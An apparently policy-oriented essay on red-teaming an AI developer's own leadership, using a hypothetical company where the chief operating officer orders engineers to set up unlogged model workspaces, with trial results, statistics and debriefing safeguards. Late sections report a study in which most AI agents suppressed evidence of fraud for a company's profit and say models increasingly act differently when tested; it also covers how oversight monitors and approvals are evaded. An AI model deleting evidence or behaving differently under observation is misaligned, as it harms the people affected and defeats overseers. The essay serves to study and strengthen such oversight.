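The ECB puts a senior executive on the control team so that its leader can refer hard decisions upward. At Larkspur, the chair of the directors' committee fills that role, and the team's leader comes from outside the company. The ECB asks for precautions with an outside leader, including vetting, a confidentiality agreement and a check that the person keeps no sensitive data afterwards. It also lets the control team's leader and the test manager go to their own superiors when they can't agree. On the company's side, the superior is usually an executive such as the chief operating officer, but at Larkspur it has to be the committee.

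Outsiders won't know how Larkspur's logging works, so the team needs at least one employee who does. Her manager's manager reports to the chief executive, so the committee could take over decisions on her pay and promotion for two years. This proposal has no obvious precedent in red teaming, but it would protect her from open retaliation. She would still have to work with people she had kept a secret from.

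The team also needs to know when somebody notices the test. The ECB wants members who can see what reaches the top of the security incident-reporting chain, but at Larkspur that chain ends with the head of security, who works for the chief executive. The simplest solution is to automatically copy every incident report to an address the committee controls. Larkspur should probably do this even if it never runs a test.

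### Powers and flags

Testers in an ordinary red-team exercise may start with an account. Here they start with a job. Larkspur's chief operating officer agrees in writing to play a dishonest version of himself, and the chief executive doesn't know. The rules of engagement give him four powers that come with his real post:

- budget: he can reserve computing time, up to a fixed sum, for a project whose name explains nothing
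- hiring: he can bring in one tester as a contractor and choose which of his staff work on the project
- exceptions: he can sign any waiver that the company's rules allow him to sign
- orders: he can tell anyone below him to do something and keep it confidential

The tester playing the executive can't threaten anyone or hint at a promotion. He gets only the technical help that a dishonest executive could order from his own staff. If the testers start looking for flaws in the software, they are imitating a hacker again.

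The power to grant exceptions may matter most at an AI developer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers delegate their research to AI agents. It lists weakening the oversight of those agents among the decisions that need explicit authorisation, and reports that senior people, including chief executives, still make such decisions. This arrangement is more reassuring about a disobedient AI system than about a dishonest chief executive.

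The flags describe what a dishonest leader would want done, and leave out how anyone would do it technically.

| Flag | Harmless stand-in | The testers reach the flag when |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged use of a model | A small public model in an empty workspace, with invented documents | The company's ordinary records show no use |
| Removal of usage restrictions | An ordinary public model that staff believe to be a less restricted version | An account gets access without the approvals that the rules require |
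| A hidden change to training | A throwaway model and a change that makes it prefer one colour | The change goes in and no record shows who asked for it |
| Silencing an alert | A false alert about a dummy account | Someone closes it on the leader's word alone |

The test doesn't involve a frontier model, its weights or any dangerous subject. The control team keeps its own complete record of every stand-in, so nothing actually goes unlogged. The test ends once someone grants access to the supposedly unrestricted model, so nobody needs to ask it anything.

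The stand-ins should resemble internal research tools as well as the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can find no problems with the best-known system and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company, such as a research model or a tool with wider permissions. A dishonest leader would probably prefer a system that fewer people watch.

### One test at Larkspur

Larkspur's written rule requires a record of every use of an internal model and two approvals for any exception. Its auditors have checked that staff normally follow the rule. The red team's goal, or flag, is to get an unlogged workspace. The results below are invented.

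The test begins with an order from the chief operating officer. Over eight months, he asks twelve engineers in different teams, one at a time, to set up a workspace for a confidential project that must leave no usage records. The project has a different name each time. The control team notes his exact words and the time, and later asks the engineer whether she knew the rule on usage records and whether she took his words as an instruction. If she thought he was only thinking aloud, the trial doesn't count. Engineers will hear about the test despite these precautions, so the team also compares the early trials with the late ones.

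The testers then sort the engineer's response into categories fixed in advance: she refuses, asks for the order in writing, sends the request for approval with a question, sends it without one, or skips approval. The chief operating officer may answer one objection with a prepared reason and must then drop the matter. Five of the twelve engineers refuse, and the other seven send the request on for approval.

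For each of the seven requests, the control team puts the first approval in place beforehand and measures what the second approver does. Four requests go to approvers in the chief operating officer's own division, and three go to the audit team, which reports to the board. The testers record whether the approver opened the request, what he asked and how long he took. An approval given after 20 seconds still counts, but the committee will want to know how quickly it was given. The division's approvers accept three of their four requests, and the auditors accept none.

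Three workspaces now run without ordinary records. The logging step tests whether anything else reveals them, such as the bill for computing time or an access record that another department holds. By the end of the next working day, the control team has told the engineer and the approver the truth and asked them to keep quiet. It leaves the workspaces running for two more weeks to see whether anyone else notices. Someone in finance queries one on the sixth day, but nobody notices the other two.

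Automatic monitoring might have caught them, but at a large developer an alert may never reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues report, using Anthropic's own figures, that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people review about 50, or one in 2,000. Software sorts the flags first, so those 50 are presumably among the worst, but an executive's quiet project may not look bad enough to be included. The control team therefore adds a few false alerts about the dummy workspace and checks whether a person reads them.

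Escalation covers whether the engineers who refused the order also reported it. Two of the five did. One called the committee's own line, and a director had the report within three hours. The other told her manager, who asked the chief operating officer whether the request was genuine. He said yes, as his script required, and the manager let it drop. The testers record who heard about the order, how quickly, and whether the report came back to the executive it was about. The second engineer's report did, and that may be the test's most useful finding, because she did what most people would do.

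In the report to the committee, two of twelve orders reached the flag without anyone noticing. That rate, 17%, has a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 48%, so it is of little use. The report should lead with the route: one division could give both approvals for a request, and there was no outside check on the result. The obvious fixes are to require one approver from outside the division, to send the committee a list of all exceptions, and to tell managers never to check a complaint with the person it concerns.

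### When to stop, and what staff are owed

The control team's leader and the chair of the committee can each stop the test alone. The chief operating officer can refuse to go on, but he can't restart a trial that they have stopped. They should stop at once if:

- anyone is about to touch a real model, real logs or real data
- an engineer is visibly distressed, or talks of resigning
- someone goes to the police, a regulator or a journalist
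- the chief operating officer departs from his script
- the testers come across what looks like real misconduct

Before a leader test, the control team should brief the regulator in confidence. In a TIBER-EU test, the control team steps in if defenders are about to report the simulated attack to the police. But in a leader test, an engineer who tells a regulator that her boss wants logging turned off is doing the right thing, and the control team mustn't talk her out of it. If the regulator has been briefed, an official can take her report seriously and then call the committee.

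If the testers find real misconduct, the exercise ends. They preserve what they have seen and hand it to the outside lawyers. They shouldn't investigate it themselves, because their expertise is in testing and they may spoil the evidence.

An outsider should explain the test to the engineer in person at the end of the next working day, with the chief operating officer there to apologise. That gives most people enough time to report the order. Telling her within the hour would be kinder, but she would have no chance to report it. Waiting a week would produce better data, but she would spend several nights worrying. She should also get a letter confirming that nothing goes into her personnel file, the right to have her answers deleted, and the name of someone independent to talk to.

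Participants need continued protection after the debriefing. If any of them loses a job or is denied a promotion in the next two years, the committee should review the decision. This includes decisions about the chief operating officer, who has deceived his boss for eight months at the directors' request.

### Who holds the findings

A dishonest leader could use a list of the engineers who obeyed, so the control team should replace names with codes from the first day. Once the debriefings are over, the team should destroy the key to the codes, except for a sealed copy that the outside lawyers keep for the two years of protection. The ECB already expects banks to control who sees the testers' report, how long they keep it and when they destroy it.

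Brundage and colleagues would share full audit reports with a company's board and its executives. In a leader test, though, the committee gets the full report first, as at Kestrel, and the regulator or the law firm holds a second copy so that a director friendly to the executives can't suppress it. Executives get a summary after the company has fixed the problems.

The findings also have to lead to changes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their results have little influence on actual decisions. Before the first order, Larkspur's committee could write down what each result will trigger. For example, executives could lose the power to waive logging if even one workspace goes unnoticed. Agreeing to that is much easier before anyone knows who failed. After the repairs, the testers can publish the number of trials and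 the share of orders that got through, without revealing how they got through.

### How little a few refusals prove

Suppose Larkspur had given the order to ten engineers and all ten had refused. If each engineer has the same chance *p* of obeying, the chance of ten refusals is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten refusals therefore wouldn't rule out that one in four engineers would obey.

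| Trials, none of which fails | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even these bounds assume independent trials. Engineers in the same team share a manager and talk to each other, so their answers will be similar. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each team and *r* measures how similar team-mates' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). If Larkspur tests 30 engineers in three teams of ten and *r* is 0.3, the 30 trials are equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 9.5% to about 31%. The correction is rough, but it shows why testing ten engineers from ten teams may give the committee more information than testing thirty from three.

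A single failure is much more informative, because it proves that a route exists. The test is good at finding such routes but poor at certifying that there are none, and few companies have 299 engineers they could deceive without everyone hearing about it.

### Two approvers with one boss

Larkspur's rule requires two approvals. If each approver alone would let through 20% of improper requests, and the two judge independently, both would approve 4% of those requests (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

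Suppose both approvers work for the chief operating officer and the second usually follows the first. If he approves 70% of the improper requests that his colleague has approved, 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 in 100, get through. That is three and a half times the four that independent approvers would pass, and not far below the 20 that a single approver would. Adding a third approver from the same division, who follows the other two 90% of the time, only lowers the figure to 12.6. Keeping two approvers but replacing the second with an outsider who decides independently brings it back to four.

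A test can measure whether second approvers follow the first. The control team tells half of them that a colleague has already said yes and hides this from the other half. If those who were told approve much more often, they are following the first approver, and the company can fix that by hiding the first decision until the second person has decided. If both groups approve equally often but far more often than outsiders do, they are probably deferring to the boss, and hiding the colleague's decision won't help.

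These averages still flatter the company, because a dishonest leader wouldn't pick approvers at random.

### Giving the order to an AI agent

Some of Larkspur's engineers may soon be the wrong people to test, because a leader who wants a log switched off may be able to ask an AI agent instead. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company was merging in November 2026, and that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August.

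Testers can give an agent the order hundreds of times in an afternoon with no obvious harm to its trust in management. This eases the problem of small numbers but doesn't quite solve it, because giving 300 copies of one model the same words is closer to asking one engineer 300 times than to asking 300 engineers. The testers need to vary the wording, the task and the excuse, and the result still applies only to that model. Models are also getting better at recognising a test and behaving differently in it, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

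*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) gives reason to expect bad results. It tested 16 recent models in a scenario where an agent could suppress evidence of fraud and harm for the sake of a company's profit. Most did so, though some resisted well. A leader can choose among models, so the most obedient one matters more than the average. The committee should therefore want results for every version that staff can use, including those that developers train to refuse less.

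### Three leaders who could defeat the test

The design fails worst against a leader who controls the board. If Larkspur's chief executive could dismiss every director, as Bankman-Fried could have dismissed any committee at FTX, no director could safely commission the test or keep its findings from her. Only a regulator or a court could do both, and she could still delay, sue and argue about scope. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest level of audit for companies that may be actively deceiving their auditors. It includes unannounced inspections, several audit teams that the company doesn't choose, rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing, and attempts to break the verification itself. Brundage and colleagues call this level infeasible today and think it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment starts soon. Until then, staff who are willing to talk protect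 a company like this better than any test.

A leader who guesses that a test is running can behave well until it ends. Larkspur's audit committee, like Kestrel's, can make that harder by giving test orders a two-year window, and it doesn't have to announce when a round has finished. If the leader stops misusing models for those two years, the test has done some good even if it catches no one.

The chief executive might also warn her staff. The committee could check for this by openly asking her to give a second round of orders herself. Engineers should find it harder to refuse her than the chief operating officer, so if they refuse her far more often, the committee should ask whether someone has told them what to say. They may also have learned from the first round.

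Worse, the test could give a dishonest leader an alibi. If an engineer catches her asking for an unlogged model, she can say it was an exercise. She can also tell a doubtful engineer to go along because it is only a test. The outside law firm should therefore hold a sealed register in which the control team enters each test order before anyone gives it. Any order that isn't in the register is real, whatever the leader says afterwards. Staff need to know in advance that, in a genuine test, nobody will tell them they can break a rule because it is a test.

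At an otherwise well-run company, the hardest leader to guard against is one who learns from the test's findings. The report shows which approvers said no and which records nobody reads, and she can plan around both. Repairing the faults before she sees the summary helps, and the ECB already lets control teams start fixing a critical weakness during a test. But she pays for the repairs, and the engineers who make them work for her, so she will learn something. The committee can also change the flags from round to round without disclosing which ones it has used, and repeat an old one six months after the repair. If the same order still gets through, the directors should scrutinize whoever was in charge of the repair.
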